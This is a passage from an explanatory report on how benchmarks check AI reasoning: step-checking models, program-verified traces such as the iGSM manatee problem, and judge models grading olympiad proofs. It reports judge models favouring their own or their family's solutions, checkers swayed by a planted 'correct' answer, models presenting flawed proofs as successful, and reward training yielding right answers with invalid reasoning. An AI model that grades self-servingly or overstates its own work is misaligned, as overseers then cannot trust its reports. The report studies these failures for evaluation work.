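Yeadon and colleagues' work suggests the disagreement could be large. In their pilot study, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact faulty step. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced separate labels by debating each solution. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed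 each label.

If two experts choose the same step half the time, a checker that matches the labels 60% of the time may be as good as an expert. On the 19 solutions where both sources and the final label agreed, the checkers found the exact step 38% of the time, compared with 26% overall. Debatable labels therefore explain some of the checkers' apparent failures, but not most of them.

Reference answers can be wrong too. The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 99 that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, they judged 16 to have an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. ProcessBench's experts could see reference solutions, so a mistake in one could have led them to mark a correct step as wrong.

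### Harder solutions and newer checkers

By the end of 2024, o1-mini averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench, which left limited room for better checkers to score higher. Hard2Verify is much harder. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a checker can't rely on a memorized answer.

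Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 had the highest score on Hard2Verify, at 69.7. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and a stricter standard, under which a step fails if it uses a theorem without justifying it properly. The drop in scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

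Scores also changed with the prompt. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected step as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. On the per-step task, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts barely improved the score.

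Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That comparison is lenient, because a model that writes 70% of its steps correctly and then approves every step has also judged 70% correctly. It only has to catch one error, without raising a false alarm, to score higher at checking than at writing.

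The newest scores are from September 2026, when Yeadon and colleagues tested eight checkers on their physics solutions. The table shows the scores for six of them, working without a reference answer. In this test, a checker gets credit for flagging a faulty solution even if it names the wrong step.

| Checker | Faulty solutions flagged | Correct solutions passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
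| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 (low effort) | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught more faulty solutions than any other model by objecting to nearly every solution, so not every model has the bias towards approval found in 2025. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models' verdicts on whole proofs, found both tendencies. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 95 valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

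### Whether to show the checker the answer

A builder usually has the correct answer and could give it to the checker. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the eight checkers the answer and told them it was right, the average of the two accuracies rose from 63.7% to 79.6% across the checkers.

Almost all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share fell by 8 points for solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, but there were only 24 of these, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The prompt had included a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

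To test whether the checkers were only comparing answers, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of them solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the correct one. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers had the true answer and 39 points lower than when they had no answer, although the steps were the same. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when it had no answer and 19% when the wrong answer was presented as correct. In the reverse test, the checkers received correct solutions with a false reference answer, and the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker marked a step in the middle of the solution as faulty, although the labels show no error there.

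A benchmark of step checking should therefore withhold the correct answer from the checker, or at least report results with and without it, and should separately score faulty solutions that reach the right answer. On these physics solutions, a program that compared the final answer with the key and ignored the steps would average 88.8%, higher than any of the eight checkers scored without the correct answer.

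## Checking reasoning steps by program

Experts often disagree about which step of a solution is wrong. A benchmark builder can avoid this disagreement by generating problems with a program that records the correct value of every intermediate quantity. A second program can then check each step of a model's solution against that record. Each problem costs little to generate and check, and the builder can replace problems that leak into training data or write longer problems without making any single step harder. However, the problems are artificial, and the model has to write its steps in a form the checker can read.

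### Running a simple program by hand

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether models can apply simple rules many times in a row without a mistake. Its benchmark, L0-Bench, gives a model a short Python function and an input. The model must list the number of each line in the order the lines run, along with the name and new value of any variable the line changes. For example, if line 3 adds 2 to a variable x that holds 4, the model should record line 3, x and 6.

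A set of rules generates the functions at random, and Python runs them to produce the correct records. Each line is easy. The functions add, subtract and test whether two values are equal, but they don't multiply, because models couldn't do that reliably. The prompt also includes four correct records for the same function with other inputs.

L0-Bench uses two scores. Whole-trace accuracy is the share of traces that match the correct trace exactly. Steps to the first error is the number of correct steps before the first wrong one. The count stops there because a wrong value can send the model into a different branch of the function, where its later lines no longer correspond to those in the correct trace.

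The benchmark has 2,000 items in four equal groups, whose records average 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. These are some of the results for the 20 models of early 2025 and before:

| Model | Thinking | Whole record correct | Average steps before the first error (maximum 125.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 95.1% | 118.6 |
| o1 | On | 92.0% | 122.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 91.5% | 115.7 |
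| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 86.1% | 114.0 |
| GPT-4o | None | 76.4% | 112.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.5% | 33.2 |

The two scores can rank models differently. On average, o1 got further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its first error, but it made an error in more of its records. GPT-4o got nearly 90% of the way through on average, yet almost a quarter of its records failed, often because it skipped steps near the end.

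Every model did worse on longer records. QwQ-32B's accuracy, for example, fell from over 95% on the shortest group to 82% on the longest. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, getting 82% of 246-step records right would still mean only about one error in 1,240 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this effect. If each step is right with probability p, and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is:

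steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. A benchmark with short problems would barely distinguish the two.

Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. It fell further when they planted errors in the model's earlier answers, except in models that think before answering. In September 2025, GPT-5 with thinking completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

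Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy differently from L0-Bench, counting a step as right if it correctly updates the previous value, even if that value was wrong. In the bakery solution with the faulty subtraction, the final division (60 / 6 = 10) would count as right. This definition measures how reliably a model carries out each step, while the number of steps to the first error measures how far a user can trust the record.

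The benchmark in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gives models arithmetic procedures and calculates the result of every step, but scores only the last one. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The software also counts the numbered steps a model writes but doesn't check them, so a model that wrote 95 wrong steps would still be recorded as having carried out all 95.

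L0-Bench checks every step, but only in a record that the prompt requests. A reasoning model writes that record after its reasoning trace, which L0-Bench doesn't examine. The function also specifies each next step, so the model never has to work out which steps a problem needs.

### The manatee problem

In iGSM, a set of computer-generated school-mathematics problems published by Ye and colleagues in 2025, the model has to choose the steps itself. Puduppully and colleagues used it in September 2026 to test how often a correct answer comes with a valid trace. One of their problems, slightly reworded, gives these facts:

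- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps, and each step gives a quantity a one-letter name.

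| Name | Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | Nothing | 18 |
| A | Manatees per marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| z | Organs per marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The third column describes the dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity calculated from it. Neither m nor z appears directly in the problem. The model has to infer that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the marsh's organs are the number of manatees times the organs in each. It also has to identify the walruses as irrelevant.

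The checker reads the trace and applies four checks:

1. The trace defines every name before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right, modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace is valid if it passes all four. The program scores the final answer separately.

Suppose the fourth step were m = A + w = 21 + 18 = 16. This step adds the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, instead of adding two kinds of organ, but its result and everything after it are still right. It fails only the second check, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

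This example also shows how strict the checker is. The problem says that Q equals A, so a mathematician could reasonably write A in place of Q. The checker compares names, so it can't distinguish a justified substitution from two unrelated quantities that happen to have the same value.

### How often right answers came with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained language models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using the design of GPT-2 (2019). The training problems had at most 15 operations, compared with five in the manatee problem. An operation is a calculation or a step that copies or states a value. Every training trace for the main model was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They tested this model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

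| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the right answers, not of all problems. Both figures in the bottom row come from the same 4,096 problems, which divide as follows:

| 23 operations | Right answer | Wrong answer |
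|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

The model gave 2,376 correct answers, 750 of them with an invalid trace. Of those 750 traces, 384 (51.2%) parsed, used only names they had defined, and had correct arithmetic, so they passed every check that doesn't require looking at the problem. The checker found their faults only by comparing them with the dependency graph.

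In the same table, valid traces still led to a right answer much more often than invalid ones, at about 94% compared with 32%.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a second model in the same way. It answered only 47.3% of the longest problems correctly, but 68% of its right answers had valid traces, the same share as for the first model. A third model, with twice as much training, answered 58.5% correctly, and 71% of its right answers had valid traces. The share of right answers with valid traces therefore seems more stable than accuracy.

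The share of right answers with invalid traces may still be too high for a well-trained model of this size. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of the longest problems, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. Even if Ye and colleagues' model had answered all the other problems correctly with invalid traces, those would have made up only 23.2% of its right answers. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and don't explain why their models did worse.

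### How a wrong step can leave the answer right

The 750 invalid traces failed in very different ways.

| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The checker couldn't parse the trace | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, but the value was the same | 234 |
| A step gave a wrong value, which was later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the end, but the answer still matched | 20 |
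| The trace referred to a name wrongly, or defined it twice or out of order | 14 |
| The trace defined a quantity that isn't in the problem | 6 |
| A step gave a wrong value that the trace never used again | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Some of these are more serious than others. In one trace that didn't parse, the model wrote a capital U after defining only a lower-case u, and a human reader might forgive that as a slip. Some of the 234 same-value cases could also be justified substitutions, like writing A for Q. Leaving out those 234 would reduce the share of right answers with invalid traces from 31.6% to 21.7%, and leaving out the unparsed traces as well would reduce it to 6.9%. The last figure is probably too low, since some unparsed traces may have contained real errors, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as invalid.

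The arithmetic in iGSM also makes it unusually easy for a wrong step to produce the right value. There are only 23 possible values, so two quantities often match by chance. Zeros are common too, and multiplying by zero gives zero even when the other factor is wrong. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of a cheetah's mitral valves by the number of cells in the wrong organ, but the cheetah had no mitral valves, so the product was zero anyway. Ordinary arithmetic with larger numbers would hide fewer mistakes.

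On the other hand, the checker misses some errors because it ignores how a step combines its inputs. One problem asked for the total number of bones in an enclosure with 2 geckos, 7 crocodiles and 1 lizard, which had 6, 0 and 8 bones each. The right calculation is 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20. The model multiplied the crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the lizard by the crocodile's:

2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68, or 22 modulo 23

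The step used the right six quantities and did the arithmetic correctly, so the checker marked the trace valid. All 20 traces marked valid despite wrong answers at 15 operations had this kind of error, as did 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. Some traces with right answers may have the same undetected error, which would make the reported share of invalid traces too low.

A benchmark builder could address both problems by rerunning the trace's formulas with different starting numbers. If each manatee had 5 ilea instead of 18, A and Q would both become 8, so writing A for Q would still give the right result. Two quantities that matched only by coincidence would usually differ after the change, and multiplying the wrong pairs would usually give a wrong answer.

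### Training on traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on faulty traces paired with the right answers. For some models, they swapped traces between unrelated problems. For others, they took the first 10% of the sentences, which contain about 21% of the tokens, shuffled all the tokens in them as a single block, and left the rest of the trace intact. They also trained a model that wrote no trace.

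| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the problems of familiar length correctly without ever writing a valid trace. In one problem, a bass has 11 of one kind of bone, a shark has the same number of another kind, and the task is to find how many bones the shark has. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and chicken wings, in which every quantity was zero, then correctly answered 11.

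That 82% mostly reflects how easy the problems were. More than half had five operations or fewer, and the model with no trace did better, at 88%. At 15 operations, the swapped-trace model scored only 20%, slightly above the about 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. The result shows that these models can solve short problems without useful written steps, but not that an irrelevant trace helped.

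The scrambled traces helped. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model got 74.9% right at 15 operations, three times the score without a trace, although none of its traces passed the checker. With 10% scrambled, the model was about as accurate as with valid traces. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can be useful to a model without being a valid derivation.

Pass-or-fail scoring makes this result sound stranger than it is. The model wrote well-formed sentences after the scrambled block. In one example, it took two correct values from the block and used them to work out the rest correctly. The checker scores that trace the same as the one about canned peas. Scoring each step on the values it was given, as Sinha and colleagues do, would distinguish the two traces.

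### Traces with unnecessary steps

A trace can also be valid but include steps that the question doesn't need. Ye and colleagues found that their models' traces rarely included such steps, and took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities to compute. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model.

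They also changed the question while leaving the rest of the problem alone. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model that was just working towards the end could seem to be selecting steps. If the manatee problem asked only for the salivary glands, the last two steps would be unnecessary.

When the questions were changed, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations. On problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps would have been needed for the original question, so the models had partly learned a habit from the training problems. More than 90% of the right answers still had no unnecessary steps, so the models usually adapted to the new question, although Puduppully and colleagues say that the models fail this test.

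### Finding a path through a maze

Research on mazes had already found that models can give correct answers with invalid traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid, using traces from a standard search method called A-star. A-star keeps a list of cells to explore, repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. Each line of the trace records a cell being added to the list or explored. *Beyond A\** (2024) had introduced this kind of trace, but judged models by the path they produced.

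Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays the trace. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, explores a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. It doesn't check whether the trace explores cells in the right order, although A-star is defined by exploring the most promising cell first. A valid trace is therefore a legal search but not necessarily a correct run of A-star.

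As in iGSM, traces were less often valid on longer problems. On mazes of familiar difficulty, the model found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had valid traces. On the hardest 500 mazes, it found 81 correct paths, and about 42 of them had valid traces.

Swapped traces had a very different effect on mazes than in iGSM. On one kind of maze, a model trained without traces solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on traces from other mazes solved 83.3%. Irrelevant traces may help because the extra text gives a model more room to compute before it answers. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless filler words helped on a task whose parts a model could work on in parallel. They suggest that the content of the trace matters more in harder iGSM problems because these need more calculations in sequence.

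Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their models further with reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1. In a test of 1,000 mazes, the model trained on mazes with loops improved from 562 correct paths to 891, but the number of correct paths that also had valid traces fell from about 456 to 387. For the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy and validity both rose. Training that rewards correct results can therefore make traces less valid, but it doesn't always.

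### Program-checked tests of newer models

Larger models can solve mazes without special training. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes presented as images, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 30. These figures count solved mazes, so they don't show whether the models' reasoning was valid.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) checks intermediate results for four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its 255 scenarios gives a model the code of a small service, such as a bank ledger or a shopping cart, with some past requests and responses. It then describes a change to the code or the stored data, and the model must predict the service's responses to 40 further requests. Running the changed service gives the correct responses.

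One of the services limits how much each customer can use. In one scenario, a code change makes the service reject any request for an amount of 1. A customer requests 1, which would have been accepted before the change, and then 3. The count after the second request is 3 instead of 4, so the model has to account for the earlier rejection to predict the count.

Because most responses stay the same after the change, a program that ignored the change would predict 75.7% of all responses correctly, slightly more than the best of the four models. Zhang's main score therefore covers only the 2,476 responses that the change affects, on which such a program would score zero. The results depended heavily on what the model could see of the earlier responses.

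| What the model saw | Affected responses predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Correct earlier responses | 54.3–61.7% |
| No responses to earlier calls after the change | 23.2–29.0% |
| Its own earlier predictions | 24.8–33.2% |

When the models relied on their own predictions, none got all 40 responses right in more than three of the 255 scenarios. The gap between the first row and the others isn't entirely due to better reasoning, because correct earlier responses also give a model something to copy. Repeating the last response to the same request scored 19.3% when the earlier responses were correct, but 2.2% when they were the model's own predictions.

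Zhang's test is closer to practical work than iGSM, since programming assistants change running services and have to anticipate the effects. But it checks only a model's predictions, not the reasoning trace behind them.

### From fixed formats to ordinary reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to frontier models. Their models were tiny and were trained only on iGSM problems, all with traces in one rigid format. Deployed reasoning models are trained far more broadly. They also often correct themselves, but the iGSM checker would reject a trace that defined a quantity twice, even if the second definition were right.

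Nwadike and colleagues recommend moving from free-form explanations towards structured steps that are easier to check. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a way to translate an ordinary trace into such steps. Each step gets a type, such as an assumption, a calculation or a logical deduction, which determines how the system verifies it. For example, a calculation can run as code. But the translation could hide errors. If a trace mistakenly adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, and the translator writes the correct formula for organs instead, the checker will approve a step that the model never wrote.

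Published estimates for ordinary text also measure different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so a different cut-off would change the figure. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. The corresponding share of invalid traces on the longest iGSM problems is 32%. This is close to the better-known 31.6% only by coincidence, because that figure is the share of right answers that had an invalid trace.

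A tester could avoid translation by using an open reasoning model trained to write its trace in the iGSM format, though the training could change how the model reasons. Telling a model to use the format would probably not be enough, because the models tested on ReasonIF almost never followed instructions about the format of their reasoning.

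## Grading free-form reasoning with people and judge models

No program can check a proof written in ordinary prose, a scientific argument, or a long trace that tries several approaches. Somebody has to read it, and because experts are slow, benchmark builders often have them grade a sample and leave the rest to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. The work has five steps:

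1. Write a rubric that says what earns and loses points.
2. Have at least two experts grade the same sample independently.
3. Measure how well the experts agree.
4. Adjust the judge model's prompt and settings until its grades match theirs, then test it on other work that experts have graded.
5. Let the judge grade the rest, and have experts review some of its grades.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs, because competitions supply hard problems, reference solutions and an established 0-to-7 grading scale. These benchmarks usually grade the written solution, not the reasoning trace.

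### Writing the rubric

A rubric divides the credit for a solution among its parts. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO, the national olympiad for top American high-school students, is about the digits of a large power in a certain base. In one rubric, a solution earns its first point by giving a formula for each digit.

A rubric can fit the reference solution too closely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted rubrics for USAMO 2026 from several reference solutions. Some drafts excluded even small variations on valid approaches, so MathArena's team heavily revised most of them. The team still found that small phrasing problems misled the judge models and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

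One way to allow for different approaches is to write a rubric for each. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) sorts complete reference solutions by approach, then matches each new solution to the approach it follows. A solution with a new idea would still lack a suitable rubric. Another way is to give the judge some freedom. A grading prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) puts mathematical validity first and treats the reference as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity". But it also requires the judge to follow the marking scheme, then later describes the scheme as advisory, so two careful judges could interpret the prompt differently.

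### Measuring how far experts agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of solutions to which two experts give the same grade. It can look high just because nearly every solution deserves the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the experts would match if each kept the same overall pass rate but chose at random which solutions to pass. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts grade 100 proofs:

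| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 90 | 4 |
| Expert A fails | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two experts each pass 94 of 100 proofs and agree on the grade for 92. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Of the ten proofs that at least one expert failed, both failed only two. Their grades would be a poor basis for testing whether a judge model can catch bad proofs.

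Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and flawed solutions. If each expert had failed half the proofs and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84. A benchmark builder should therefore include many flawed proofs in the sample and publish the distribution of grades alongside both measures.

On a scale from 0 to 7, a one-point disagreement matters less than a six-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by giving each pair of grades a weight, w:

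w = (difference between the grades)² / 49

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(w × observed share) / Σ(w × expected share)

A three-point disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this measure on 48 proofs made by planting errors in reference solutions to USAMO 2025. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Experts often differ by a point even with a detailed rubric, so we shouldn't expect a judge model to match one expert exactly.

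### Expert grades for olympiad and university proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade full solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They started within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested were unlikely to have seen them in training. The study eventually covered 11 reasoning models, each with four attempts per problem. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each solution independently, and the maximum total for the six problems was 42 points.

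The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 12.6 points (30%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models got 2.0 points or fewer. Yet models of that time matched top human competitors in contests that check only numerical answers. Nearly all the attempts were presented as successful solutions. The first mistake was most often a logical flaw, such as an unjustified step, and rarely an arithmetic error.

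Scores were much higher a year later. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these results for proofs from USAMO 2026 and for competition problems that need only a final answer:

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

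The two columns cover different problems, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder proofs are for a model than final answers. MathArena also warns that proof competitions are too small to compare models reliably. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance, although different problems may account for part of it.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested a wider range of mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed for minor gaps in the presentation. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. Results varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every differential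 equations problem but on only 27.3% of combinatorics problems.

### How judge models go wrong

Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing their experts with judge models, which received the rubric, a correct solution and an example of grading. The judge o3-mini gave its highest total, 23.8 points, to solutions by QwQ, which the experts had given 1.2. It gave its own solutions 19.5 points, about 22 times the experts' 0.9. It also ranked the models in the wrong order, so correcting for its generosity alone wouldn't fix the grades.

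Later judge models did better but still approved many flawed proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven judge models with their experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of these models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates, as are the figures for sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rejected.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Raw agreement with experts | Kappa |
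|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |

Llama 4 Maverick's raw agreement of 74% is only slightly better than the 68% that a judge would get by passing every proof. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of mistakes offset each other. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%. Someone who chose a judge only by how closely its pass rate matched the experts' would pick DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-5.2 Pro, even though GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

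Known error rates make it possible to correct a judge's overall pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − flawed passed) / (1 − sound failed − flawed passed)

If GPT-5.2 Pro passed 60% of a new set of proofs, the corrected estimate would be (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.09 − 0.38), or about 42%. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new proofs, and they may not be. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 too low, probably because it penalised proofs for omitting steps that experts accept as common knowledge.

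Style can influence grades too. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics, though the correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.17). GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such pattern, which is some evidence against the explanation that better proofs contain more notation. Length is also hard to separate from quality, because a longer proof may be more complete. A benchmark builder can test for the effects of length and notation by having the judge grade a proof, then grade it again with padding or extra notation that leaves the mathematics unchanged.

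Which model wrote a solution had a large effect on the judge's scores in one study and almost none in another. In Petrov and colleagues' study, o4-mini's scores were the closest to the experts', but it favoured OpenAI's models, scoring their solutions an average of 8.5 points above the experts' totals, compared with 2.8 points for other models. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges hardly favoured their own model family after controlling for the quality of the proofs.

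The final answer can also sway a judge. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues described earlier, the share of faulty solutions that checkers flagged fell by 39 percentage points when they were told that the wrong answers were correct. Checkers may also have been worse at finding faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer, but there were too few such solutions to be sure.

### What makes judges more reliable

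Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 judge models with and without a rubric and reference solution. The best weighted kappa without these materials was 0.53. Adding them raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, and every judge remained below 0.70, a level sometimes considered acceptable for scoring students' work. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the materials because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

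Gonzalez and colleagues argue that changing the rubric does little. When they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised unproved advanced theorems, the correlation between its grades and the experts' only fell from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had used the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have disagreed with them more. The small change therefore suggests that the judge mostly didn't apply the new rules. A clearer version of the experts' own rubric might still help.

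Grading a solution several times helps if the judge's grades vary between attempts. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a single grade from a small Nemotron model correlated at 0.56 with human grades on 90 proofs, and the mean of five grades correlated at 0.73. Combining Nemotron with two Gemini models raised the correlation above 0.8. These figures can't be compared directly with weighted kappa, because correlation isn't lowered by consistently generous grading. A judge that gave every proof two points too many could still have a correlation of 1.

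The rule for combining judges' votes also affects which proofs pass. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous pass made each pass more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepted more of the sound proofs. If three judges each passed 38% of flawed proofs and 91% of sound ones, and their mistakes were independent, requiring all three to agree would let through only 5% of the flawed proofs but reject a quarter of the sound ones. In practice, judges often miss the same subtle error, so unanimity would catch fewer flaws than this. The paper also found that the best cheap open models matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost.

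For USAMO 2026, MathArena used a jury of three models that could run code to check calculations. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote each proof in a standard format, without changing its mathematics, to reduce the effect of style. If the judges' grades were not close, each judge read all three evaluations and graded again. The lowest grade from the last round counted. MathArena's team then reviewed every solution. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's scores were above or below the scores after this review.

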